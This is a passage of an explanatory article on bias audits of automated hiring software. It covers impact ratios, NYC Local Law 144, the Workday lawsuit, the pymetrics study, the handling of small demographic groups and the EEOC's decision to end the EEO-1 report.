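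People could catch some of these mistakes by reviewing rejected applications. *How are employers automating their recruitment processes*, from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, describes a tension between efficiency and meaningful human involvement, which was most noticeable when employers rejected people. Checking every rejection takes much of the time the software was supposed to save.

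### The Workday lawsuit

A US court may soon have to decide how discrimination law applies to this kind of screening. Virtually all Fortune 500 companies use Workday's screening software, according to Gao and colleagues. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* (2026) adds disabled applicants to these groups.

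The ruling lets the claims go forward but doesn't establish that Workday discriminated. The case was still unresolved in August 2026. The reported claims don't concern veteran status, but the outcome could affect veterans indirectly. If a court holds a vendor responsible for what its software does with résumé text, vendors will have a stronger reason to test for proxies themselves instead of leaving that to employers.

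## How bias audits group applicants

Vendors and employers usually test screening software for bias by sorting applicants into groups and comparing the groups' selection rates. Each group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. Both figures depend on how the auditor defines the groups, so different groupings of the same applicants can show a large disparity or a small one.

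Auditors often compare impact ratios with 0.8 because of federal guidelines from 1978. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) quotes their four-fifths guideline, under which US agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The EEOC has called this guideline "merely a rule of thumb". It covers groups defined by race, sex or ethnicity, but not veterans.

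A ratio below 0.8 doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019) explains that employers are liable only for an adverse impact that is unjustified or avoidable. But under the guidelines, an employer with a low ratio has to show that the test is valid. The paper suggests that vendors keep ratios above 0.8 to spare cautious customers that task. This legal background is unsettled, since a 2025 executive order put liability for unintended discrimination under review.

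### Forty women in a pool of 2,000

Suppose an employer's software screens 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 40 of the women are veterans.

| Group | Passed | Selection rate | Impact ratio, compared with men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 400 of 1,000 | 40% | 1.00 |
| All women | 340 of 1,000 | 34% | 0.85 |
| Women who are not veterans | 336 of 960 | 35% | 0.88 |
| Women veterans | 4 of 40 | 10% | 0.25 |

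An auditor who compares only men and women gets a ratio of 0.85, which is above the 0.8 threshold. Veterans are just 4% of the women, too few for their results to bring the ratio below the threshold. It would have been 0.84 if the software had rejected all 40 of them and 0.94 if it had passed them all.

A separate comparison by veteran status could miss the problem too. If 160 of the men are veterans and 64 of them pass, male veterans pass at the same rate as other men. Across both sexes, 34% of veterans (68 of 200) and 37% of everyone else (672 of 1,800) then pass, a ratio of 0.91. The auditor sees the low rate for women veterans only by combining sex with veteran status.

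The group's size also depends on the question the employer asked. Denise would be one of the 960 if the employer used the federal questionnaire, but probably one of the 40 if it used Greenhouse's own question set.

To judge whether chance could explain a gap between two groups, researchers often calculate:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here s₁ and s₂ are the selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. If both groups had the same chance of passing, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5% of the time. It is 3.8 for men compared with women veterans and 2.8 for men compared with all women. Chance is an unlikely explanation for either difference, even though the ratio for men and all women is above 0.8.

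Data on 40 women veterans support only a cautious conclusion. Their true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 23%, which would put the ratio between 0.10 and 0.58. The cause is also unclear from these figures. Most of the 40 might, for example, have applied for one job that few people get.

A less extreme result would be harder to interpret. If 10 of the 40 had passed, the ratio would be 0.63, but z would be 1.90, just short of the usual standard. If women veterans had the same 35% chance as other women, a group of 40 would still have a ratio below 0.8 about 31% of the time. An auditor who relied on the four-fifths guideline alone would raise many false alarms about small groups.

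### New York City's categories

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers to screen candidates with certain automated tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the results. The city began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023.

The auditor must calculate selection rates and impact ratios for the sex and race or ethnicity categories in the EEO-1 report, and for combinations of the two. The city's main example has two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups and 14 combinations. Veteran status is not a required category, so an audit of the 2,000 applicants above could report an impact ratio of 0.85 for women without separating out the veterans. Age and disability are not required categories either. Gerchick and colleagues cite research that attributes this partly to industry lobbying.

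If the EEOC goes ahead with its proposal to end the EEO-1 report, the city may need to write its own list of categories.

Combined categories can reveal gaps that single ones hide, but in a small group, one selection can change the ratio substantially. In the city's example, women as a whole have an impact ratio of 0.98, while Native American or Alaska Native women have 0.79. The second figure is based on 17 women, seven of whom the software selected. If it had selected one more, their ratio would have been 0.90.

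Auditors may leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. They must explain why and still publish the category's number of applicants and selection rate. A percentage is an odd test of whether a group is too small to measure. In an audit of 100,000 people, the auditor could leave out a group of 1,900, although its selection rate would typically be accurate to within about 1 percentage point. In another of the city's examples, with only 168 applicants, several groups of four people exceed 2% and so need impact ratios.

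The 40 women in the earlier example make up exactly 2% of the pool, so the auditor would have to include them if the law covered veterans. But women veterans are about 0.7% of the US labour force, so most auditors could still leave them out.

Applicants whose sex or race is unknown aren't counted in any group. The auditor must report how many there are, but not how many of them were selected. If Robin declines the gender question, that number goes up by one. The city's main example has 250 such people, and its ratios would be the same whether the software selected all of them or none.

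New York City bars auditors from filling these gaps with inferred demographic data, such as labels based on names. The rule is sensible because such labels are often wrong for non-binary people and Chinese women, but it leaves many applicants uncounted. An employer with too little data of its own can use test data or, under certain conditions, data from other employers.

### What the law doesn't cover

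The law doesn't cover several of the tools described earlier. It applies only to people who have applied for a specific position, so a recruiter who searches public profiles with SeekOut's filters doesn't need an audit. A rule that rejects anyone with a six-month gap between jobs is probably exempt too if the employer wrote the whole rule, because the law covers only techniques in which a computer at least partly chooses the inputs or their weights.

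The law also applies only where the software's output replaces human judgement, overrules it or counts for more than any other single factor. Employers decide for themselves whether their software meets this test. Those who conclude it doesn't will publish nothing, and outsiders can't easily tell whether they are right.

For software that produces scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the sample's median score. Employers rarely use the median as their cut-off. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above it, the audit reports an impact ratio of 1, even if the top 20 scores belong to 15 men and five women. If the employer interviewed only those 20 people, the ratio for women would be 0.33.

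The law requires an audit but does not require a particular ratio, so a low ratio has no automatic consequence. An employer with a low ratio may still be violating other discrimination laws.

### What employers have published

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for bias audits because they knew of no central public collection. By early November 2024 they had found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, so an audit that compared only men with women would have missed them.

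The results were often incomplete. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing, and in several the missing applicants far outnumbered the rest. To see how much this could matter, the researchers assumed that all the missing people belonged to the group they were examining. They then calculated the lowest and highest selection rates that the group could have had:

lowest rate = selected / (applicants + x)

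highest rate = (selected + x) / (applicants + x)

In the city's main example, 250 people have missing information. The software selected 555 of 1,181 women, but because of the missing information, the women's impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.81 to 1.17. For the 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, it could be anywhere from 0.05 to 1.84, a range so wide that readers can learn almost nothing from it about how the software treated them.

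Under this assumption, 70% of the published impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they instead assumed that people with missing information were distributed among the groups in the same proportions as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%. The audits therefore can't rule out discrimination by the software, though neither percentage shows that it occurred. Auditors could narrow the range by also publishing the selection rate for people with missing information.

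Some audits had more basic faults. One used randomly generated applicant scores, which can't show how the software treats anyone. In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which should be impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate. Several employers posted results so similar that they appeared to come from the same analysis. The city allows employers to share data, but readers often couldn't tell how many of the people in an audit had applied to the company that published it.

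### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective", citing problems with how the city handled complaints and checked compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The state's auditors examined 32 companies and found 17 potential violations that the city had missed, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city agreed to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations. DCI conducts bias audits, so it benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement.

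In August 2026, the lawyers Cunningham and Witt still presented the Comptroller's findings as a key development under the law. The agency responsible has since become more aggressive in general. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research division under the commissioner, Sam Levine, and advises companies to list the automated employment tools they use. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published in 2025, and public evidence of a later one is hard to find.

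### One vendor and 156 employers

The city lets auditors combine data from different employers and different kinds of job. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses real hiring recommendations to show how much this can hide. The study covers about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people, made between December 2018 and December 2022. They were for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, all of which used the same vendor, pymetrics.

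Applicants to these employers played 12 or 16 short online games designed to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees from random people in the pymetrics database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5. On average, the models recommended 58.2% of the applicants to each position. Employers probably rejected most of the others without further review.

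Researchers at pymetrics had earlier pooled the results for all positions and found no group with an impact ratio below 0.8. Bommasani and colleagues found the same when they pooled the data. The software recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. Dividing the lowest rate by the highest gives an impact ratio of 0.90.

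The researchers then examined each position separately, because federal guidelines call for assessing discrimination job by job. They counted a position as having adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant.

| Result | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio for all positions pooled | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 10.62% | 5.32% |
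| Applicants who applied to at least one of them | 30.70% | 18.53% |
| Share of the group's applications sent to them | 25.87% | 14.74% |
| Number of those applications | 39,986 | 115,317 |
| Extra recommendations if rates had been equal | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The percentages are based only on positions with enough data, and equal 82 of 772 positions for Black applicants and 47 of 883 for Asian applicants. In hundreds of tests, some results will look significant by chance, so the team used a stricter standard that limits the expected share of false alarms to 5%. Without that correction, the percentages rise to 17.6% for Black applicants and 8.5% for Asian applicants.

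To show how pooling can hide such gaps, Stanford HAI gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.71 |
| Finance | 35 of 100 | 55 of 100 | 0.64 |
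| Both together | 105 of 200 | 105 of 200 | 1.00 |

Pooling can also hide a gap that disadvantages the same group in every job. For example, the software might recommend 80% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants for one job, and 40% and 30% for another. The ratio of the Black rate to the white rate is 0.75 for both jobs. If white applicants split evenly between the two jobs, but four out of five Black applicants apply to the one with the higher rates, the pooled rates are 60% for white applicants and 54% for Black applicants. The pooled ratio is then 0.90, as in the real data.

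In the pymetrics data, the pooled figures may have looked acceptable because positions with small gaps outnumbered positions with large ones. Strong gaps in opposite directions were probably not the main reason, since only 0.5% of positions had adverse impact against white applicants. Grouping similar jobs still hid most of the adverse impact. Architecture and engineering was the only occupational group with ratios below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

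This happened even though the company had tried to remove bias from each model, and outside researchers whose study it funded had confirmed that seven models were designed to avoid adverse impact during training. The people who later apply for a job can differ from those in the training data, so a model with a good ratio in training can have a poor one in use.

### Whom the study could count

Bommasani and colleagues used only the race that applicants reported themselves, and had no names to guess it from. The form used US government categories plus "Other". Race was missing for 59.83% of applicants, and the analysis excluded positions where fewer than 30 people had reported it. The researchers expect that, as a result, they undercounted both the positions with adverse impact and the people affected.

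For gender, 28.31% of applicants answered "Male", 19.47% "Female", 0.17% "Prefer Not to Say" and 0.07% "Other". The remaining 51.97% had no recorded answer. Unlike many of the datasets described earlier, this one records refusals, other answers and missing data separately. About 2,400 people answered "Other", fewer than two per position on average, so a job-by-job analysis could show almost nothing about applicants like Robin. The published breakdown of applicants covers gender, race and country, but not veteran status.

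The US categories also fit the data poorly. Only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country, and the most common city was London. "Asian" could describe an applicant in India or an American whose grandparents came from Korea. The four-fifths guideline doesn't bind employers in most of these places, though it is still a useful way to measure a gap.

Stanford HAI claims in its summary that the tools "increase racial bias", which goes further than the evidence. The study didn't compare the software with hiring by people for the same jobs, and it had no independent measure of how well applicants would have performed. It found large disparities in the software's recommendations, but can't show whether another method would have produced smaller ones. Software that reads résumés might also behave differently from software that scores games.

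The researchers also found that the software repeatedly rejected some of the same people, a problem that comparing groups cannot fully capture. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none. If each position had rejected 41.8% of applicants independently, the figure would have been about 3%. Applicants' game results stayed on file for 330 days, so similar models scored the same person on the same results, and some employers shared a model.

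Applying to more positions would have lowered the risk of being rejected everywhere. In a test of 939 applicants and 495 models, at least 52 models recommended each applicant. In a more realistic simulation, people would need to apply to 25 positions to bring that risk below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. The people rejected everywhere may share no legally protected attribute, in which case an audit by race, sex or veteran status would not find them.

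### Measuring groups that are too small

Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors examine each position separately, but this makes every group smaller. If a job has two non-binary applicants and the software rejects both, their impact ratio is 0. If each had a 40% chance of selection, both would be rejected 36% of the time. Publishing the ratio could unfairly suggest discrimination and would reveal that both applicants were rejected. Auditors therefore have good reasons not to report such figures on their own.

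If auditors always exclude small groups, however, a group could be missing both when researchers design a fairness method and when an auditor checks it. Simson, Fabris and Kern found that researchers often discard or merge small groups when they develop these methods. In the COMPAS court data, for example, Asian and Native American defendants each made up less than 1% of the total, so New York's 2% option would let an auditor leave both out.

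Auditors can instead borrow strength, which means using data from other years, jobs or groups to make an estimate more stable. The simplest way is to combine several years. If 4 of 40 women veterans passed in each of three years, the total would be 12 of 120, and the plausible range for their true pass rate would narrow from 4–23% to about 6–17%. But the software may have changed over those years. Under New York's rules, the auditor chooses the period and should explain any limits on the data.

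An auditor can also combine jobs without mixing up their different selection rates. For each job, the auditor calculates how many people in the small group would pass if they had the same chance as everyone else, then adds up the results. Suppose 60 non-binary applicants are spread over 30 jobs, and 18 are expected to pass. If their chances were equal, 8 or fewer would pass less than 1% of the time. This method would let an employer detect a general penalty against people like Robin, though it could still miss a penalty in some jobs that is offset by an advantage in others.

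A multilevel model borrows from other groups. It pulls each group's rate towards the average with the same formula as smoothing in target encoding, but uses the data to set λ, the weight on the group's own rate. In a simplified version:

λ = n / (n + p(1 − p)/τ²)

Here n is the size of the group, p is the average rate, and τ is the typical difference between a group's true rate and the average. If groups usually differ a lot, the model relies more on the group's own results. For the 40 women veterans, with the 35% rate for other women as the average, the estimates would be:

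| Typical difference between groups (τ) | Estimated pass rate | Impact ratio, compared with men |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 19% | 0.48 |
| 5 points | 27% | 0.68 |
| 2 points | 33% | 0.83 |

The same four passes can therefore give a ratio on either side of 0.8. Multilevel estimates are usually more accurate across many groups, but they can hide a group that the software treats unusually badly. To estimate τ well, an auditor needs results for many groups, not just two or three. Auditors who use this method should also publish the original counts so readers can see how much the model changed the result.

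An auditor can avoid the shortage of applicants by using matched résumés that differ only in military service, the kind of test suggested earlier for language models. With enough pairs, the auditor could detect even a small penalty for service. The test would not show how real women veterans fare, because they may differ from other applicants in ways the invented résumés leave out.

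## The dispute over using fixed categories in fairness work

An auditor needs a list of groups to compare, and people who study or enforce discrimination law disagree about whether such lists do more good than harm. Some want to keep fixed categories because they see no other way to measure discrimination. Others would keep them but record several facts about a person's race or gender instead of one. Some scholars object to recording race and gender as a data field for each person, because they regard both as relations between people, not traits of individuals. Others want employers to stop recording the categories.

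On December 8, 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to end the EEO-1, the yearly report on the make-up of large employers' workforces, which was an important win for opponents of recording. Much of the evidence on both sides comes from the arguments over that report.

### Keeping fixed categories

A woman who applies for a job as a truck driver and hears nothing can't tell whether the company prefers men, but an investigator who counts the women among its drivers may be able to. If women hold at least 4% of truck driving jobs nationally, a company with 200 drivers would have two or fewer women by chance only about 1% of the time. Such a count gives the investigator a reason to ask questions, though it doesn't prove discrimination. The investigator can compare companies only if they all use the same categories.

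*US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026) reports that the EEO-1 provided such counts for more than 50 million employees at about 73,000 employers. Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democrat on the commission, cites Vallarta, a Californian supermarket chain, as an example. The EEOC alleges that Vallarta failed or refused to recruit, hire or promote people who weren't Hispanic, and the chain's EEO-1 data showed that almost all its staff were Hispanic. No employee or applicant had complained. A speaker at the public hearing recorded in the EEOC's *Meeting of August 11, 2026* (2026) quoted the court's account of how the investigation began.

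Employers also use the categories to check their own hiring. Michael Eastman of the Center for Workplace Compliance, an employers' association, told the hearing about a factory that asked its staff to recommend people for jobs. Nobody had designed the scheme to exclude anyone, but the company's figures showed that it kept producing similar applicants and hires. Without the figures, managers would have noticed only that it filled vacancies quickly.

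The EEO-1 covered the workforce in one pay period and had no figures on applicants, hiring, promotion or pay. Some of its defenders credit it with more. A speaker from the National Women's Law Center told the hearing that a trucking company's report had compared the women and men who applied with those the company hired. The form had no place for those numbers, so the report could have shown only that few of the drivers were women. The EEO-1 also could not have revealed the gaps that Bommasani and colleagues found, because those concerned applicants.

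The main objection to fixed categories is that officials draw their boundaries for poor reasons and then move them. In its Federal Register proposal, the EEOC calls the categories "largely arbitrary" and lists changes in its own forms. The first EEO-1 didn't count people with origins in Southeast Asia in any minority group. Forms for governments and schools in 1973 and 1974 counted them as white, and the 1978 EEO-1 moved them to "Asian or Pacific Islander". The EEOC points out that a single Asian category can't show whether an employer treats Koreans and Indians differently. Kenneth Marcus, who chairs a Jewish civil rights organisation, said at the hearing that Jews often disappear in such data because Jewish identity combines religion, ancestry and ethnicity.

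Supporters reply that a flawed category needs repair but can be useful in the meantime. Suppose a company promotes 10% of the staff it treats as white and 5% of those it treats as Asian, but a fifth of the staff recorded as Asian are treated as white. The recorded Asian promotion rate is then 6%, so the ratio of the Asian rate to the white rate is 0.6 instead of 0.5, and the gap looks smaller but is still visible.

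This reply works for gaps between categories, but it doesn't address differences within one. If the company favoured its Korean staff and held back its Indian staff, their combined rate could look normal. A single veteran code can likewise hide the difference between infantry and supply units. So a large gap between imperfect categories is a useful warning, but finding no gap is weak evidence that everyone is treated alike.

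### Recording several dimensions

One way to repair a category is to separate the facts it combines. Hanna, Denton and two colleagues at Google (2020) propose this for race in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*. They criticise fairness studies for treating race as a single fixed attribute, and draw on the sociologist Wendy Roth's list of its dimensions. The right-hand column of the table applies the list to hiring.

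| Dimension | Meaning | Possible use in hiring research |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | How people describe themselves in their own words | Writing questions that applicants recognise |
| Self-classification | The answer people choose from a fixed list | Comparing applicants with official statistics |
| Observed race | The race that others take a person to be | Studying recruiters' reactions to a name or face |
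| Reflected race | The race people think others take them to be | Studying why some people expect rejection and don't apply |
| Phenotype | Skin colour and other physical features | Testing software that analyses video interviews |
| Ancestry | A person's family origins | Studying bias against people of a particular origin |

These dimensions can differ within one person, as Robin's passport, identity and perceived gender do. A researcher who doesn't know which dimension a column records can't interpret it fully. The COMPAS court data have this problem. The journalists who obtained the data got the defendants' race from a Florida sheriff's office, and one of them told Hanna and colleagues that he didn't know how the office had classified people. Clerks may have asked the defendants, copied other records or judged by appearance.

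The EEO-1 has changed which dimension of race it records. In the 1960s the EEOC told employers to classify staff by looking at them and discouraged direct questions. In 2005 it made employees' own answers the preferred method. An analyst who compares figures from 2000 and 2010 may therefore be comparing observed race with self-classification, although both columns are labelled "race".

Recording more dimensions divides people into smaller groups. The last version of the EEO-1 had ten job categories, seven racial or ethnic categories and two sexes, so each employee belonged in one of 140 cells. At the hearing, the president of Stand with Asian Americans asked the EEOC to divide the Asian category, which covers more than 20 national origins. Hmong, Cambodian, Bangladeshi and Burmese workers have jobs and wages that differ significantly from the Asian average. With 20 groups in place of one,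 the form would have 520 cells. An employer with 100 staff would average one person for every five cells, and many of the staff would be easy to identify.

Supporters of more detail can answer that no analysis has to use every dimension. Analysts can merge detailed groups later, and a government agency with data on millions of workers can study groups that a single company can't. A researcher testing recruiters needs observed race, while a company comparing its workforce with census figures needs self-classification. This answer is persuasive for national statistics and research, but a company with 100 employees would usually do better to record one dimension, state which one, and leave the rest to larger studies.

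### Race and gender as relations

Hanna and colleagues also make a more basic criticism. A table with one column for race and another for typing speed makes both look like facts about the applicant. They argue that race is a feature of institutions and of relations between people, and that institutions created racial categories while distributing land, work and rights. In their view, race is real and greatly affects people's lives, but it could have been different.

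*Racial categories in machine learning* (Benthall and Haynes, 2018) discusses two US Supreme Court cases about who could become a citizen. In 1922 the court refused citizenship to Takao Ozawa, a Japanese man, because he was "clearly of a race which is not Caucasian". A year later it refused Bhagat Singh Thind, from India, because he wasn't white, even though he did count as Caucasian. The court used a different definition to exclude each man, so a person's race in the legal record depended on more than ancestry or appearance.

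Benthall and Haynes think this history creates a dilemma for anyone who designs software. A model that ignores race will learn the existing inequality from the data and repeat it. A model that uses racial categories, even to correct unfairness, strengthens the categories, which they consider unequal by definition. They describe a cycle in which:

1. people assign a race to someone on the basis of appearance, class or ancestry;
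2. housing, schools and employers separate people by race;
3. separated groups receive different opportunities and have different outcomes;
4. those outcomes then seem to confirm that the categories describe real differences.

Their proposed solution is to use unsupervised learning, in which software finds patterns without labelled examples, to detect groups that live apart or rarely appear in the same social networks. Designers could then apply a fairness correction to these groups. In hiring, a program might find two clusters of applicants who attended different schools, lived in different districts and had few former colleagues in common. If the employer interviewed 40% of one cluster and 20% of the other, an auditor could detect the gap without recording anyone's race.

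Hanna and colleagues agree with much of the criticism but have three objections to the proposed solution. Race has effects of its own, and using a substitute measure avoids measuring them. Groups that live apart may not be the groups that matter in employment or criminal justice. And people will probably treat the new groups as races, as customers of genetic testing companies do with ancestry results despite scientists' warnings.

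The method also suits race better than gender. Women and men mostly live in the same districts, and often in the same households, so a search for residential segregation wouldn't separate them. Work histories would separate nurses from electricians, but a female electrician would fall into the mostly male cluster. An auditor comparing clusters would miss the gap that Kaya and Bogers found among Danish electricians. Even for race, a researcher would need some racial data to check that the clusters contained the right people. Benthall and Haynes can reply that they aim to reduce segregation, not to reconstruct race. That aim is worthwhile, but an employer pursuing it still has to find out separately whether its recruiters reject people because of their race.

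### Changing sex while holding everything else fixed

In 2020 the philosopher Lily Hu and the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann raised a related objection to causal models, which many researchers use to define discrimination. A causal model is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Sex might have one arrow to a person's college, another to gaps in employment and a third to the hiring decision. A researcher can then calculate a direct effect of sex:

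effect = P(hired | do(sex = man, X = x)) − P(hired | do(sex = woman, X = x))

P is a probability, and X stands for the other features, such as education and experience. "Do" means the researcher sets a value in the model instead of observing it. If the model gives a man a 30% chance and a woman with the same features a 20% chance, the direct effect is 10 percentage points.

The calculation assumes modularity, meaning that a researcher can change one part of the diagram while the other parts work as before. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that sex doesn't meet this condition. In their view, expectations about childcare, authority and suitable work are part of what being a woman means in a particular society, not separate effects of being a woman in the way a cough is an effect of a virus. If a researcher removes all these expectations, the bodily difference that remains is not what makes sex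 discrimination wrong.

A hiring example shows what is at stake. Suppose Denise has a two-year gap in her employment, and an experimenter sends employers her résumé under her own name and under the name Dennis. Other pairs of résumés have no gap. The invented results are:

| Interview rate | No gap | Two-year gap |
|---|---|---|
| Dennis | 30% | 25% |
| Denise | 30% | 15% |

Employers perhaps assume that Denise was caring for children during the gap and that Dennis was looking for work, so the gap has a different meaning under each name even though the experimenter kept the wording the same.

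The rate for Denise with a gap is 15 points lower than the rate for Dennis without one, and the share due to sex depends on the order of the calculation. If the analyst changes the name first, sex accounts for none of the difference and the gap for all 15 points. If the analyst adds the gap first, the gap accounts for 5 points and sex for 10. Neither order is more correct, which supports Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's claim that sex isn't a separate factor with its own effect.

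A defender of causal models can accept this and keep the model. Statisticians call it an interaction, where the effect of one factor depends on another, and a causal diagram can include interactions without violating modularity. The experiment also clearly shows that a résumé with a gap receives 10 points fewer interviews under a woman's name than under a man's, and Title VII prohibits employers from judging a woman's career break more harshly than a man's. The experimenter changed a name, which can be done while the rest of the page stays fixed. The experiments by Eames and by Kline and colleagues are sound for the same reason, as long as readers take them to measure how employers respond to names and pronouns, not the effect of sex as such.

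The objection is much stronger when a researcher has only past records and asks what would have happened if Denise had been a man. That man might not have attended the same college, joined the Reserve or taken two years off. Keeping every detail of Denise's life produces an unusual man, so the researcher may change some details, but has to decide which ones without an answer from the records. A researcher who compares women and men with identical gaps in employment is treating the gap as a fair reason for rejection. Someone who thinks employers should ignore time spent raising children would leave the gap out of the comparison and find more discrimination in the same data.

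Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to study what an attribute means socially and then argue openly about whether a decision was wrong. Critics can fairly object that this gives an auditor no number to publish. But an auditor's number already depends on a judgement about which features to hold fixed, so auditors should state that judgement beside the result.

### Whether the argument applies to veteran status

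The argument is weak for the legal code, because a person's veteran status can change while everything else about them stays the same. When the Labor Department reinterpreted the wartime class, the naval clerk became protected without any change in experience, skills or reputation. Congress could protect Denise in the same way by adding reservists to the list. The effect of such a change is well defined and can be measured.

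Documents also settle most disputes about who counts as a protected veteran. Congress defined the category and has changed the definition, so it is as much a political creation as any racial category. But the code doesn't misdescribe a deeper fact about the person, because protected veteran status exists only in law. An official who records Denise as "not a protected veteran" is right, even though that reveals little about her.

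The argument against fixed categories is somewhat stronger when applied to employers, who respond to something looser than the code. To them, "veteran" may suggest discipline, poor health, rigid habits or an older man. In the test by Karvonen and Marks, a language model evaluated the same military background differently depending on the race and sex suggested by the candidate's name, much as the meaning of the employment gap differed for Denise and Dennis.

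Another, simpler problem is that an experimenter can't remove ten years in the Army from a full-time soldier's résumé and leave the rest unchanged, because the applicant must have done something else in those years. Kleykamp's comparison of military and civilian experience therefore measures the difference between two careers, and the result depends on which civilian career the experimenter chooses.

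### The end of the EEO-1 report

The EEOC's Republican majority rejects routine recording for other reasons. In July 2026 it proposed ending the EEO-1, and in December it adopted the final rule. The rule also ends similar reports by unions, public schools, and state and local governments, according to Claims Journal's *Agency Ends Requirement for Employers to Report Data on Worker Race, Sex* (2026). It leaves in place separate reporting laws in states such as California, Illinois and Massachusetts.

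Andrea Lucas, who chairs the EEOC, argues that the reports may promote racial stereotyping and encourage employers to discriminate. She says an employer that has to count its staff by race and sex each year will see an imbalance, fear an investigation and favour some applicants over others to correct the figures. In 2023, white men were a third of the workforce in the EEO-1 data but held 52.7% of executive and senior management jobs. The data can't show how much of that gap is due to discrimination, and a company that promoted fewer white men just to close it would be breaking the law.

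Lucas told NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) that after the murder of George Floyd in 2020, a number of companies published their figures and then began to choose people by race or sex, and that some paid managers for reaching diversity targets. The EEOC's proposal cites a 2024 appeals court decision about Novant Health, which fired a white male executive during a drive to increase the number of women and Black people in leadership. The court held that a reasonable jury could find that he lost his job because of his race or sex.

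That case shows that the harm Lucas describes can happen, but not that the federal report causes it, because companies can set targets using their own records. Karla Gilbride, the EEOC's general counsel under President Biden, told the hearing that the proposal gives no example, from 60 years of reporting, of an employer that discriminated because it had to file a report. David Fortney, who spoke for an association of large employers and federal contractors, said the Labor Department examined EEO-1 data in all of its more than 4,000 audits during Trump's first term and found no quotas.

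One of Eastman's examples conflicts with Lucas's theory, because demographic data exposed the practice that Lucas wants to stop. A company reviewing its promotion figures noticed an unusual pattern and discovered that some managers believed they could take race or sex into account. The company corrected those managers and retrained the people who made the decisions. Donald Tomaskovic-Devey, a sociologist who has worked with the data for 25 years, told the EEOC that to find companies that systematically discriminate against white men, he would look in the reports it was about to abolish.

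Kotagal argues that enforcement will suffer. In July she spoke of "kneecapping" the agency, and in December she warned that "erasing data won't erase discrimination" but would make it harder to prove. Lucas answers that investigators can still demand records from an employer when they have a specific charge to examine. According to Fortune (2026), she also said at Harvard that she couldn't protect Black workers without collecting information about those who had applied or already worked for an employer. She objects, however, to collecting it from every large employer in advance.

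The disagreement is about cases in which nobody complains. People who never got an interview seldom know who did, and Vallarta shows that the reports could lead investigators to such cases. How often they did is less clear. Rachel Morrison, a former EEOC lawyer who supports the new rule, told the hearing that investigators didn't use the reports for enforcement. Chai Feldblum, a former Democratic commissioner, said in Bloomberg Government's *EEOC Plan to Cut Race, Sex Reports Carries Downsides for Agency* that the reports guided investigations but were cited less often in litigation. Both accounts could be true if staff glance at a report early on and rely on other evidence in court.

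Morrison's best argument is that the EEOC has never collected figures on religion or pregnancy, yet enforces the law on both. Enforcement is therefore possible without routine data. It may be less effective, though, and nobody at the hearing estimated how much religious or pregnancy discrimination the agency misses.

Voluntary reporting won't fully replace the lost data, because the companies that publish their figures aren't typical. Meredith Benton, whose research firm works with a group that campaigns for disclosure, described 1,090 companies whose reports from 2016 to 2020 were available. Of these, 637 had never published their figures, which became public only through a freedom of information request. Management at those 637 companies was 19.3% "diverse" on average, compared with 23.8% at companies that reported voluntarily. The average for all 1,090 was about 21.2%, so a researcher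 who relied on voluntary reports would overestimate it by 2.6 percentage points.

The cost of the reports is another reason for the change, though the figures are confusing. The EEOC (2026) puts the cost to employers at almost $275 million a year and says more than two million have to file. Axios' *EEOC votes to stop collecting race and sex data on U.S. workers* (2026) calculates that this is about $135 each. But only about 73,000 employers appear in the EEO-1 data, and if they bore most of the cost, the average would be closer to $3,800. Neither amount is large for a company with at least 100 employees. Economists at the hearing objected that the estimate leaves out what employers will spend on supplying the same facts later, in investigations and lawsuits.

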